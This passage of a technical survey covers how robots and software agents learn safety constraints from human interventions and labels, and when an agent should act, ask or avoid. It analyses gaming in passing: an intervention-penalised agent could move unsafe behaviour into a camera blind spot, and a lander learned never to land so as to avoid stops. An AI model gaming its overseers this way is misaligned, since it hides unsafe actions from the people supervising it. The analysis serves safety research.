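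EIL assumes that the human considers some region of states and actions good enough, leaves the robot alone inside it, and takes over as soon as the robot leaves. The robot learns a score $Q_\theta(s,a)$, in which lower is better, and each part of a run gives an inequality:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q_\theta(s,a) &\le B && \text{while the human leaves the robot alone,} \\
Q_\theta(s,a) &> B && \text{just before a takeover,} \\
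Q_\theta(s,a_h) &< Q_\theta(s,a') && \text{during a takeover.}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $B$ is a fixed threshold, $a_h$ is the human's action and $a'$ is any other action. Training penalises each violated inequality by the size of the violation. With $B = 0$, a score of −0.5 adds no penalty for a step the human accepted, but adds a penalty of 0.5 for a step just before a takeover.

The value of $Q_\theta$ matters only in relation to other scores and the threshold. Despite its notation, $Q_\theta$ is not a safety critic, because it does not satisfy the Bellman equation and so does not estimate expected cost. In EIL, the designer uses a simpler rule to label earlier actions, choosing how many steps before a takeover count as bad. Crossing the threshold then means both that the human would intervene and that the action is unacceptable.

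Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, tested the method on a model car at one-tenth scale that had to take a sharp right turn without a collision. The car planned 15 steps ahead, about three metres, so they labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. They compared EIL with HG-DAgger, which learns only from the human's corrective actions, and with behavioural cloning, which imitates recorded human driving. The table shows how many steps each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions, and how jerkily it steered after training:

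| Method | Steps of human control | Total steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

The results do not show that learning from the human's inaction makes a robot safe sooner. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions in half as many total steps as EIL and kept slightly further from obstacles. EIL drove much more smoothly, because HG-DAgger learned to weave from examples that were mostly abrupt recoveries. Spencer and colleagues did not compare EIL with an agent that knew the true constraint, and they measured the steps needed to reach collision-free driving but not the number of collisions along the way.

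Two simulated experiments show how much EIL depends on the expert. When the expert intervened very readily, the learner saw too narrow a range of states and needed more of the expert's time. When the expert hardly intervened, the learner received too little correction. In a separate racing game, an expert that scored similar-looking states inconsistently limited the learner's performance.

The assumption of a sharp boundary is not well supported. EIL would label the steps before a takeover as bad even if the human stepped in only because progress had stalled, which is the pattern Teegavarapu and colleagues found. Korkmaz and Bıyık's MILE avoids a sharp boundary by predicting the probability of intervention.

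### Learning from labels on whole stretches

An annotator who watches a recording can judge whether anything unsafe happened, which is a more direct question than a live supervisor can answer. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) built a constraint model from such judgments. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), has no intervention model because nobody intervenes during a run.

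The annotator watches a run, which the system divides into segments, and marks each segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. If $p_t$ is the model's probability that step $t$ is unsafe, the whole segment is safe with probability

$$\prod_t (1-p_t).$$

In principle, training could adjust the $p_t$ until these products match the labels. But if each $p_t$ is 10% in a segment of 500 steps, the product is about $10^{-23}$. Chirra and colleagues found that the training signal either vanished or exploded on segments this long.

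They therefore use a *surrogate loss*, an easier objective that stands in for the original. It gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. If $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $n_{\text{safe}}$ count how often a step appears in segments with each label, the best possible estimate is

$$p(s,a) = \frac{n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)}{n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a) + n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)} .$$

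The method assigns a cost of 1 to a step if this estimate exceeds one half, and 0 otherwise. Truly unsafe steps occur only in unsafe segments, so their estimate is 1. The estimate for a harmless step can also exceed one half if the step often occurs in unsafe segments. If the cart passes a doorway 100 times and 60 of those passes are in segments that later include a collision, the method treats passing the doorway as unsafe.

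With correct labels and data on every state and action, the learned cost can be too high but never too low, so a policy that meets the budget under the learned cost also meets it under the true one. Shorter segments reduce the overestimate but require more labels. The agent's own experience corrects underestimates of danger more readily than overestimates. The agent avoids places where the model overestimates the danger, so it never collects the evidence needed to correct the model there. It keeps visiting places where the model underestimates the danger, and those visits supply the missing labels but cause real violations.

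To save time, RLSF shows the annotator only novel runs. It converts each state into a short code that similar states share, and selects a run if enough of its states have codes that the annotator has not yet seen. The number of selected runs falls automatically as the agent's behaviour becomes familiar. In one comparison, this rule did better with about 1,950 queries than random selection or selection by the model's uncertainty did with 2,000 each.

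Chirra and colleagues compared RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that was given the true cost. PPO-Lagrangian penalizes cost and adjusts the penalty until the agent meets the budget. The table shows results for four of their eleven benchmark tasks. The first two allow no violations, so for these the table gives the share of steps that broke the constraint. The other two allow a total cost of 40 and 35 per run, respectively.

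| Task | Labels | RLSF: reward; violations or cost | True cost given: reward; violations or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle between two boundaries | 890 | 36.4; 1.9% | 45.3; 0.4% |
| Walk under a speed limit | 4,170 | 2,783; 0.05% | 2,947; 0.16% |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 7.9 million | 24.7; 35.1 | 26.2; 34.2 |
| Push a block among obstacles | 6.4 million | 2.7; 30.5 | 6.0; 26.1 |

On seven of the eleven tasks, RLSF came within about 80% of the performance of the algorithm given the true cost. This comparison puts RLSF at a disadvantage because it uses RLSF's average over six runs but the other algorithm's best run.

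The number of labels is a greater concern than the reward. In the two obstacle tasks, contact with an obstacle was so brief that the researchers labelled each step separately, and the 7.9 million labels come from 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps. At the 0.8 seconds per judgement that Saunders and colleagues measured in Pong, a person would need about 73 days without a break to label them all. A script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels, so they contained no human error. The experiments therefore support whole-run labels as a practical way to learn simple limits on position and speed, but not yet as a way to learn small, scattered hazards.

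A cost learned with one agent can also help train another. Chirra and colleagues used the cost learned with a simple point robot to train a four-legged robot on two of the tasks, with no new labels. Compared with a four-legged robot trained on the true cost, it broke the constraint less often in one task (0.18% of steps against 0.63%) and had a slightly lower total cost in the other (37.3 against 40.9). Its reward was about a quarter lower in the first task and a sixth lower in the second.

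### When the budget is unknown too

RLSF must be given the budget. TraCeS (Low and Kumar, 2025) removes this requirement, and its annotator judges only whether a run as a whole was acceptable. A run can contain several small violations and still pass, so the model has to learn both the costs and the total cost that the annotator tolerates.

After every step, TraCeS estimates the probability that the run so far is acceptable. The *safety credit* of a step is the new estimate divided by the previous one. If the estimate goes from 0.98 to 0.96 and then to 0.24, the last two steps have credits of 0.98 and 0.25, so the last step accounts for most of the drop. Multiplying all the credits gives the probability for the whole run, so TraCeS can learn the credits from one label per run. A credit cannot exceed 1, so a later good action never makes up for an earlier unsafe one.

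The same action can be acceptable early in a run but exceed the budget later, so the model also keeps a compact summary of the run so far. The agent then learns under a constraint on the sum of the logarithms of the credits, which is meant to keep at least 90% of its runs acceptable.

Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on twelve simulated control tasks with a true cost budget of 25, which the method was not given. After training, its average cost was below 25 in all twelve. In the eight tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, it used between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled runs. PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true cost and budget, exceeded 25 on average in three of these eight. TraCeS earned between 79% and 99% of PPO-Lagrangian's reward in seven of the eight tasks and more reward than PPO-Lagrangian in the other. In one walking task, TraCeS had an average cost of 24.1 with a standard deviation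 of 3.9 between training runs, so some of those runs probably ended over budget.

TraCeS did not outperform RLSF in every task. RLSF, which was given the budget, earned more reward and behaved more safely in two tasks, and it needed fewer labels in two others. A script produced the labels for both methods. Both also started from models trained on a collection of safe and unsafe runs, which may not be available for a new kind of robot. Low and Kumar trained theirs to about 95% accuracy before the agent began to learn.

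The credits are also of limited use as early warnings because they drop most sharply in the five steps after the accumulated cost passes the budget. An agent that waits for such a drop would ask for help too late, so it needs a critic to carry the signal back to earlier steps.

### A forbidden set with a guaranteed miss rate

Unlike these methods, the one in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) guarantees how many unsafe states it will catch in new runs, and it needs only a small number of labels. It uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold with a known error rate from the ranks of past observations, whatever the distribution of the data.

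A person watches runs of a fixed policy and ends any run that becomes unsafe. Each ended run leaves one *error state*, the state at the moment of the stop. The method measures the distance from each of the $N$ error states to its nearest neighbour among the others and sorts these distances. For a tolerated miss rate $\epsilon$, it takes the distance in position

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

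as a radius $r$. It then raises an alert whenever the robot comes within $r$ of any recorded error state. With 25 error states and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the radius is the 21st smallest distance. If the next error state comes from the same distribution as the first 25, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and it falls inside the region with a probability of at least 21/26, or 81%.

The resulting guarantee is

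$$P(\text{no alert} \mid \text{the run becomes unsafe}) \le \epsilon .$$

The guarantee on the miss rate holds for any measure of distance, even a poor one, but it doesn't limit false alarms. A region that covers the whole warehouse would satisfy it. Feldman and colleagues reduce false alarms by also comparing the distance to the nearest error state with the distance to the nearest safe state. With 25 error states, the lowest miss rate they can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. This guarantee is for the average over possible sets of training data, so the miss rate with a particular set can be higher. An alert at the moment when the human would have stopped the robot counts as a success, so the guarantee includes no time to react unless the labeller stops runs early.

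"Unsafe" here means unsafe in the labeller's judgement. The guarantee also requires the new runs to resemble the old ones, with the same policy, similar starting conditions and the same standard of judgement. If the distribution of error states shifts by a total variation distance of $d$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, the guaranteed coverage falls by

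$$\frac{N}{N+1}(2d-d^2).$$

With 25 error states and a shift of 0.1, the guarantee falls from 95% to 77%. In a simulated test, changing how often each type of collision occurred did little harm as long as the data contained some of each type. When one type was missing from the data, the miss rate rose steeply as that type became more common.

An agent that acts on the warnings causes such a shift itself. Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated quadcopter whose planner did not know about the obstacles in the room. From 25 collisions and a number of safe flights, they built several modified controllers and flew each 50 times:

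| Controller | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Original planner | 52% |
| Safety critic with a recovery policy | 50% |
| Planner with a penalty for entering the flagged region | 30% |
| Planner that treats the flagged region as an obstacle | 32% |
| Switch to recorded safe flights when the plan enters the region | 14% |

Planners that avoided the region still hit the corners of obstacles, because the region did not cover those corners. The best controller flew as before until its plan triggered an alert, which kept the warnings valid up to that point. It then steered towards an earlier flight that had proved safe. None of the controllers had access to the true obstacle locations, so it is unclear how far the results are from the best achievable.

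The safety critic performed poorly because it had so little data. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the recovery policy chose actions unlike any in the data, and that the critic wrongly predicted low risk for them. The original version of the method they copied used several hundred error states and kept improving the critic as the robot acted, while theirs used 25 and did not train the critic further. A critic trained on so few failures should not be the only check on whether an agent acts.

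Two other experiments used human judgements, each from a single labeller who was one of the researchers. In the first, the labeller watched 200 simulated flights through a gate and stopped 45 of them. Warning systems built on part of these data kept their average miss rate below the chosen limit on the rest. In the second, the labeller marked 52 of 100 simulated flights as unsafe, and the modified controller then made 30 real flights. It avoided some of the behaviour the labeller had rejected, such as flying through a ladder, but the researchers do not report how many violations occurred or compare it with a controller that knew the constraint.

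### Constraints from demonstrations alone

If nobody stops, corrects or labels the agent, it can still try to infer constraints from watching an expert. Most methods of this kind assume that the reward is known and that the expert earns as much of it as the constraints allow. They then look for the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. If a shortcut would have earned more and the expert never took it, they infer that a constraint forbids it. Feldman and colleagues need neither assumption, and Low and Kumar point out that demonstrations both safe and close to the highest reward are hard to collect. Inferring constraints this way also tends to forbid whatever the expert did not do. A driver who always takes a wide detour around a narrow passage may know that the passage is dangerous, may prefer the wider route, or may never have noticed the passage. The demonstrations are identical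 in all three cases, so a method that assumes an expert with perfect knowledge and no other preferences will forbid the passage in each.

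## Why an intervention does not prove that an action was unsafe

A driver's detour may reflect danger, preference or ignorance, and a supervisor's stop is ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose a warehouse requires its carts to stay at least half a metre from people, so that an action is unsafe if it would break this rule. Every action then falls into one of four cases:

| | Supervisor stops the cart | Supervisor does nothing |
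|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | Someone is kneeling behind the pallet, and the supervisor sees them on a camera and halts the cart | The supervisor is on the phone, and the cart passes 20 cm behind a worker who never notices |
| Safe action | The passage is empty, but the supervisor halts the cart because the corner looks risky | The cart drives through the empty passage |

A log of interventions records only whether a person stopped an action, but a constraint model has to estimate whether the action was unsafe. People also stop safe actions for reasons unrelated to risk, such as stalled progress. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that because supervisors cannot see the robot's whole plan, they may steer it towards a different solution that is no safer, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right.

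### How many stopped actions were unsafe

Suppose 2% of the cart's actions are unsafe, and the supervisor stops 90% of the unsafe actions and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 actions, 20 are unsafe and the supervisor stops 18 of them. The other 980 are safe and the supervisor stops 49 of them. That makes 67 stops, an intervention rate of 6.7%. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a stopped action was unsafe:

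$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{stop}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.018}{0.067} \approx 27\%.$$

Nearly three quarters of the stops therefore involve safe actions. This happens even though the supervisor is fairly accurate, because safe actions outnumber unsafe ones by 49 to 1 and the supervisor mistakenly stops a small share of the safe ones.

In general, if the supervisor stops a share $r_u$ of unsafe actions and a share $r_s$ of safe ones, then

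$$q = r_u\, p + r_s\,(1-p).$$

A perfect intervention model learns $q$. To recover $p$ from it, the agent also needs $r_u$ and $r_s$, which both change with the supervisor's attention. The table shows what happens per 1,000 actions when attention or danger changes. In the table, lower attention reduces both kinds of stop by the same proportion.

| Situation | Unsafe actions | Stops | Unsafe actions missed |
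|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive supervisor | 20 | 67 | 2 |
| Attention falls by half | 20 | 33.5 | 11 |
| Danger falls by half | 10 | 58.5 | 1 |
| Attention falls by 13% | 20 | 58.5 | 4.3 |

When the supervisor's attention falls by half, the number of stops also halves. An agent that treats stops as a measure of danger would conclude that it had become twice as safe, although the supervisor now misses more than five times as many unsafe actions. The share of stopped actions that were unsafe stays at 27%, so checking every stop would not reveal the change.

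The last two rows have the same intervention rate for different reasons. A million more records would make the estimate of that rate more precise, but there would still be one equation with three unknowns. Poletti and colleagues had the same difficulty when they fixed their supervisor's readiness to stop at 1.

### Evidence that can separate the two

*Observed violations* help if something other than the supervisor detects them, such as a proximity sensor on the cart. In the last two rows of the table, the sensor would record about 1 and 4.3 violations per 1,000 actions. With counts this small, chance could hide the difference over a single shift, but over 10,000 actions the expected totals would be 10 and 43.

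The supervisor can also give a reason for each stop, for example by pressing one button for danger and another for slow progress. This filters out many stops that have nothing to do with safety. It does not correct honest mistakes, such as a nervous supervisor pressing the danger button at an empty passage, or reveal unsafe actions that the supervisor missed.

A reviewer can fill that gap by watching recordings of a random sample of unstopped actions and judging whether each was unsafe. With the attentive supervisor, only 2 of the 933 unstopped actions are unsafe, so a random sample of 100 would contain none about 80% of the time. Sampling suspicious actions more often, then weighting the results to correct for this, is more efficient. Auditing both stopped and unstopped actions gives estimates of $p$, $r_u$ and $r_s$, provided the reviewer can tell which actions were unsafe.

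### The outcome that a block removes

The reviewer also has to judge stopped actions even though nobody saw what they would have done. If the supervisor halts the cart before the passage, nobody finds out whether it would have passed too close to someone. Statisticians call this unseen result a counterfactual outcome.

Leaving out the stopped actions makes the estimated rate of violations too low. Of the 933 actions that the supervisor allowed, 2 were violations, a rate of 0.21%, which is about a tenth of the true 2%. A constraint model trained only on these outcomes would badly underestimate the danger, especially where the supervisor was most vigilant. If the supervisor halts every cart at one passage, the data contain no outcomes from that passage. Treating every stop as unsafe makes the estimate too high. The 67 stops and 2 missed violations would give a rate of 6.9%, more than three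 times the true one.

People can sometimes work out what would have happened without the intervention. After a stop, they can check whether a ladder was blocking the passage, or use a simulator to run the stopped action from the recorded state. Both methods are less reliable when the hazard is a person who might have moved. The simulation's accuracy also depends on how well the simulator represents people and whether the sensors recorded everything relevant.

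### The case for learning from stops alone

An agent that should avoid everything its supervisor objects to may not need to distinguish danger from the supervisor's other reasons for stopping it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach, giving a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step, with no task reward and no separate safety constraint.

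In one example, a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision. An agent that imitates the driver learns to brake hard, while an agent that is penalized for the intervention learns to avoid the situation that led to it. Learning from the penalty also doesn't require the human to be good at the task, because noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well.

The agent's value function then predicts

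$$Q(s,a) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k I_{t+k}\Big],$$

where $I_{t+k}$ is 1 if an intervention follows step $t+k$ and 0 otherwise. Apart from the minus sign, this is a safety critic with interventions in place of safety costs. RLIF therefore has a long-range intervention model, which also serves as its constraint and its task objective.

In simulated walking and hand-control tasks, Luo and colleagues report that RLIF performed on average two to three times as well as the best methods of the DAgger family, which imitate human corrections. Its advantage grew as the simulated expert became less skilled. They also trained a real robot with a human supervisor. These results depend on *when* the human intervenes. In their main simulated model, the expert usually intervened (for example, with 95% probability) when the agent's action was clearly worse than the expert's according to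 a reference value function. Such interventions carry information about the whole task, so a separate task reward adds little.

The formula for $q$ shows what the agent loses if the stops are less informative. RLIF penalises safe actions that the supervisor stops and does not penalise unsafe ones that the supervisor misses. In the cart example, 73% of the penalties would fall on safe actions. The agent would receive no penalty for an unsafe action in a camera's blind spot, so it could reduce its penalties by moving its unsafe behaviour there.

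### Avoiding stops is not the same as doing the task

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* examines what happens when a supervisor objects to only some kinds of bad behaviour. Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's intervention rate is

$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, q(s,a).$$

The possible values of $d$ form a many-sided solid, and the intervention rate is linear in $d$, so the policies with the lowest rate form one face of it. That face is a single point, the best policy, if the supervisor stops every departure from the best action. If the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, the face is large and includes many policies that never do the task.

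One experiment used a simulated lunar lander and a supervisor who stopped it only when it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground and never land, which met its objective perfectly because the supervisor then had no reason to stop it.

The proposed remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), also keeps the agent close to an earlier policy $\pi_0$, which may come from imitating demonstrations:

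$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-q(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\Big].$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's choices differ from the old policy's, and $\omega$ sets how much this difference matters. Among the policies that avoid stops, RIFT then favours one that resembles $\pi_0$, which at least attempts to land. The table shows how often the lander succeeded when the simulated supervisor became less reliable:

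| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on time and without errors | 62–66% | 99% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Makes a false stop in 90% of good runs | 67% | 91% |
| Makes a false stop in 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

In RIFT, a randomly missed stop only weakens the average penalty, but a false stop ends the run and hides every later state. The run therefore lacks both the outcome of the blocked action and everything the agent would have done next.

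RIFT supplies the missing information about the task, but it does not separate danger from the supervisor's habits. When the supervisor reacted only to the lander's horizontal movement, RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground, which this supervisor never flagged. RIFT also needs the earlier policy, $\pi_0$, to contain useful information. When the researchers trained $\pi_0$ on the intervention signal alone, it succeeded in nearly half of its runs, and RIFT barely changed that. More generally, the paper proves that if several distinct patterns of behaviour avoid stops equally well, no fixed rule for choosing between them is best for every task.

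All the supervisors in these experiments were simulated. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested RLIF with human supervisors. Four participants supervised six learning methods on two simulated robot tasks, and RLIF failed to learn within the allotted number of steps. One possible reason is that when people intervene because progress has stalled, the last action before the intervention receives the whole immediate penalty, even though it may be no worse than the actions before it.

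### When the human's corrections are inconsistent

The human's actions during a takeover are not always a good guide. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the human's corrections with the actions the fully trained robot would have taken in the same states, and the robot's actions scored at least as well.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, address this with a method called SiLRI. They fit a model of the human's actions to demonstrations and takeovers, with a mean $\beta(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_\beta(s)$ for each state. The robot maximises its task reward under the constraint

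$$\|\pi(s) - \beta(s)\| \le \kappa\, \sigma_\beta(s),$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the robot's action and $\kappa$ sets the overall tolerance. Suppose people steer a cart around a tight corner with a standard deviation of 1 degree and across an open hall with one of 8 degrees. With $\kappa = 1$, the cart may depart from their average by 1 degree at the corner and by 8 in the hall.

To apply the constraint, SiLRI learns a weight $\lambda(s)$ for each state and trains the policy to minimise

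$$\frac{-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\|\pi(s)-\beta(s)\|^2}{\lambda(s)+1}.$$

The weight rises where the robot departs too far from the human and falls towards zero where the robot stays within the tolerance. A large weight makes the robot imitate the human, while a small one lets it follow its own estimate of the task reward.

Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with real robot arms. In one, the robot had to hang a decorative knot on a small hook, which human operators themselves found difficult. SiLRI reached a steady 100% success rate after 60 minutes, while HG-DAgger fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated. In a bin-closing test, a fixed weight of 0.5 worked well at first, but performance dropped as more poor corrections arrived. The researchers also compared two operators on a pushing task, a skilled one who took 99 steps on average and an unskilled one who took 125. SiLRI's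 success rate stayed at around 74% with both operators. HG-DAgger averaged 63%, with a lower confidence bound that dropped to 40%. The comparison included only one operator at each skill level, so it is limited evidence about how skill affects training.

SiLRI has neither an intervention model nor a constraint model as this report defines them. Its constraint limits departure from human behaviour, not danger, and fixed boundaries on the arm's movement provide the physical protection. The amount of departure it tolerates is also a poor guide to safety, because people were least consistent where the task required precision, and a precise movement near a hazard may be both inconsistent and dangerous.

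Under the operators' instructions, some interventions did not depend on danger. Operators were to control the robot throughout the first three to five attempts, regardless of what it would have done. After that, if the robot went badly off course, they were to leave it alone until time ran out. If this happened twice at the same place, they were to step in earlier on the next attempt, and after five failures in a row they were to demonstrate the whole task again. The same movement could therefore lead to a takeover on one attempt but not on another, and an intervention model trained on these records would partly learn the schedule set by the instructions.

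### When an intervention becomes warranted

Even a run that is certain to end in harm contains many steps at which stopping would be premature. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) labels the right time to stop separately from whether the run is unsafe. Its monitor supervises software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, moving data and working with other agents. Before each action, the monitor chooses to continue, ask for clarification or stop.

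Each unsafe run has three labels. The *signal* is the first step at which the risk is visible, the *boundary* is the step that violates the policy, and the *last preventable step* is the last step at which intervening can still prevent the harm. Suppose an agent collects customer records for an authorised report, then enters an outside address as the recipient (the signal), copies the records to a folder it is not allowed to use (the boundary), and sends a link to the records (the last preventable step). Stopping the agent while it is collecting the records would block legitimate work, even though the run as a whole is unsafe.

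The monitor's reward in training depends on these labels:

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or anywhere in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, with harm still to come | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

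For each step, the training procedure samples several responses to the same history and compares their rewards. A correct early decision to continue is therefore not penalized if the monitor misses the violation later in the run. Safe steps and steps that call for intervention receive equal total weight, because routine steps would otherwise dominate training.

The monitor also learns from its own false alarms. It writes rules that explain why some suspicious-looking actions are harmless. The system keeps a rule only if it clears at least half of the false alarms used to test it and none of the matched real violations. The monitor then sees these rules during training, but not afterwards.

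Gu and colleagues evaluated two sizes of the monitor on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks. The table compares both sizes with three other monitors. A late intervention counts as a miss.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs never interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
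| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |

ShieldAgent missed the fewest unsafe runs, but it interrupted about two thirds of the safe ones. On both measures, the smaller StepSafe monitor did better than StepGuard, the strongest earlier open monitor, and the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol did better than either StepSafe monitor. The value of scoring timing separately is clearest for Qwen3Guard, which flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs but only 24.4% in time. In a separate analysis of unsafe runs, the smaller StepSafe monitor first intervened at the last preventable step or one step before it in 59.1% of cases, and earlier in 19.5%.

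Recorded runs avoid the missing-outcome problem because nobody blocked the harmful actions, so the labeller can see where each run led. This is practical for software agents in test environments, but not in a warehouse, where collecting the recordings would mean allowing thousands of collisions. Recordings also introduce hindsight, because the labeller reads the whole run before marking the first visible sign of danger. A risk may then look obvious at a step where a live supervisor would have had no reason to object. One language model proposed the labels and another checked them, so their agreement does not show that a person would have recognised the danger at the same step.

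## Deciding whether to act, avoid or ask

StepSafe uses hand-picked rewards for continuing, asking and stopping. An agent with good estimates of $p$ and $q$ can instead work out the best choice from the loss associated with each option.

### Comparing expected costs

Suppose the warehouse cart is at the fork, nobody is watching, and the supervisor always answers questions correctly. If the cart asks, it pays 1 for the supervisor's attention. It then drives through if the passage is safe, or pays another 3 for the detour if it is not. With $p$ as the probability that the passage is unsafe, the expected costs are:

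| Option | Expected cost | $p=0.005$ | $p=0.02$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | $100p$ | **0.50** | 2.00 | 30.00 | 80.00 |
| Ask | $1+3p$ | 1.02 | **1.06** | **1.90** | 3.40 |
| Avoid | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | **3.00** |

Acting has a lower expected loss than asking when $100p < 1+3p$, or $p$ below $1/97$ (about 0.0103). Asking has a lower expected loss than avoiding when $1+3p < 3$, or $p$ below about 0.667. The cart should therefore act below the first threshold, ask between the two, and take the detour above the second. It asks at a danger of only 2% because a collision is so much worse than a question. Above 67%, the supervisor will probably answer "unsafe", so the cart saves the supervisor's time by taking the detour without asking.

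For other costs, the two thresholds are

$$p_{\text{act}} = \frac{C_{\text{ask}}}{C_{\text{harm}} - C_{\text{detour}}}, \qquad p_{\text{avoid}} = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{ask}}}{C_{\text{detour}}}.$$

If the penalty for asking is 2 instead of 1, the cart asks only when the probability is between about 0.021 and 0.333. If the penalty is above 2.91, it should never ask.

Mistaken answers mainly change the upper threshold. If the supervisor gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, whether or not the passage is safe, asking has an expected cost of $1.15 + 7.7p$. The lower threshold rises slightly, to 0.012, but the upper one drops from 0.667 to 0.24. Above 0.24, the detour is better than asking because the supervisor might call an unsafe passage safe.

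*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a robot that has just failed at a task. The robot can carry out the repair that matches its own diagnosis, or first ask a person what went wrong. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one carries 10 more, and a question carries 3. The person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. With these numbers, the robot should ask when its diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. If the penalty for a question is 6, the threshold falls to 24%, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask.

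An agent may also be able to find the answer itself. In Pathak and Krishna's simulations, a simple classifier identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time from the robot's force measurements, while no classifier that used images exceeded 55%. Reading the right sensor could therefore make a question unnecessary. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models software agents that can search old records before they ask. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. The second has a 17% chance if the first fails, and the third has a 10% chance if both fail.

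In their model, the cost of a question also varies. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because the answer may arrive while it works. When several agents share one person, the best question to answer next depends on all the waiting questions, so no ranking that scores each task separately is always optimal. Across 864 synthetic cases, a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other had an average cost 18–31% lower than three standard rules. For a fleet of carts, the cost of asking should likewise rise above 1 when other questions are already waiting for the supervisor.

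### When somebody is watching

Now suppose a supervisor is watching and can take over. A takeover costs 4, and the supervisor stops a share $r_u$ of unsafe actions and a share $r_s$ of safe ones. The expected cost of acting is then

$$4q + 100\,p\,(1-r_u), \qquad \text{where } q = r_u\,p + r_s\,(1-p).$$

The first term covers the takeovers, both justified and mistaken. The second covers the unsafe actions that the supervisor misses. With $p = 0.02$ and a false-alarm rate $r_s$ of 5%, the result depends heavily on the supervisor's attention:

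| Share of unsafe actions caught | $q$ | Cost of takeovers | Cost of missed unsafe actions | Total cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.7% | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 5.5% | 0.22 | 1.40 | 1.62 |

Asking costs 1.06 in both cases. The cart should therefore act if the supervisor is attentive and ask if the supervisor is distracted, even though the passage is equally dangerous in both cases. Acting and asking cost the same when the supervisor catches about 59% of unsafe actions.

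For this calculation, the agent needs an estimate of $r_u$ in addition to an ordinary intervention model, which predicts almost the same $q$ for both supervisors because most of their stops are again false alarms. The agent can get this estimate from the audits described earlier.

This rule lets the cart rely on the supervisor to catch unsafe actions. With a supervisor who catches 90% of them, the threshold for acting rises from 0.0103 to about 0.077. Suppose the cart drives into 1,000 passages, each with a 7% chance of being unsafe. Of the 70 unsafe ones, the supervisor catches 63 and misses 7. If the supervisor becomes less attentive and catches only 30%, but the cart's estimate of the catch rate does not change, the supervisor misses 49.

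The designer can prevent this by requiring the cart to ask or avoid whenever $p$ exceeds a chosen cap, however likely a rescue may be. If the estimates of $p$ are correct, the share of unsafe actions among those the cart takes without asking then stays below the cap, even if nobody is watching. However, with a cap of 0.0103, the cart at $p = 0.02$ must ask, at a loss of 1.06, when acting under an attentive supervisor would have meant a loss of 0.47. A cap is less necessary in a system like HIRL, where the game waited for the human to judge every action, so the main drawback of relying on the human is the time it takes them.

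The intervention model remains useful under a cap because it can make the cart ask more often. Suppose $p$ is only 0.005 and a nervous supervisor stops 30% of safe actions and 90% of unsafe ones. The expected penalty is about 1.26 for acting, mostly because of needless takeovers, and 1.02 for asking. The cart therefore does better to ask first than to risk an interruption halfway through the passage.

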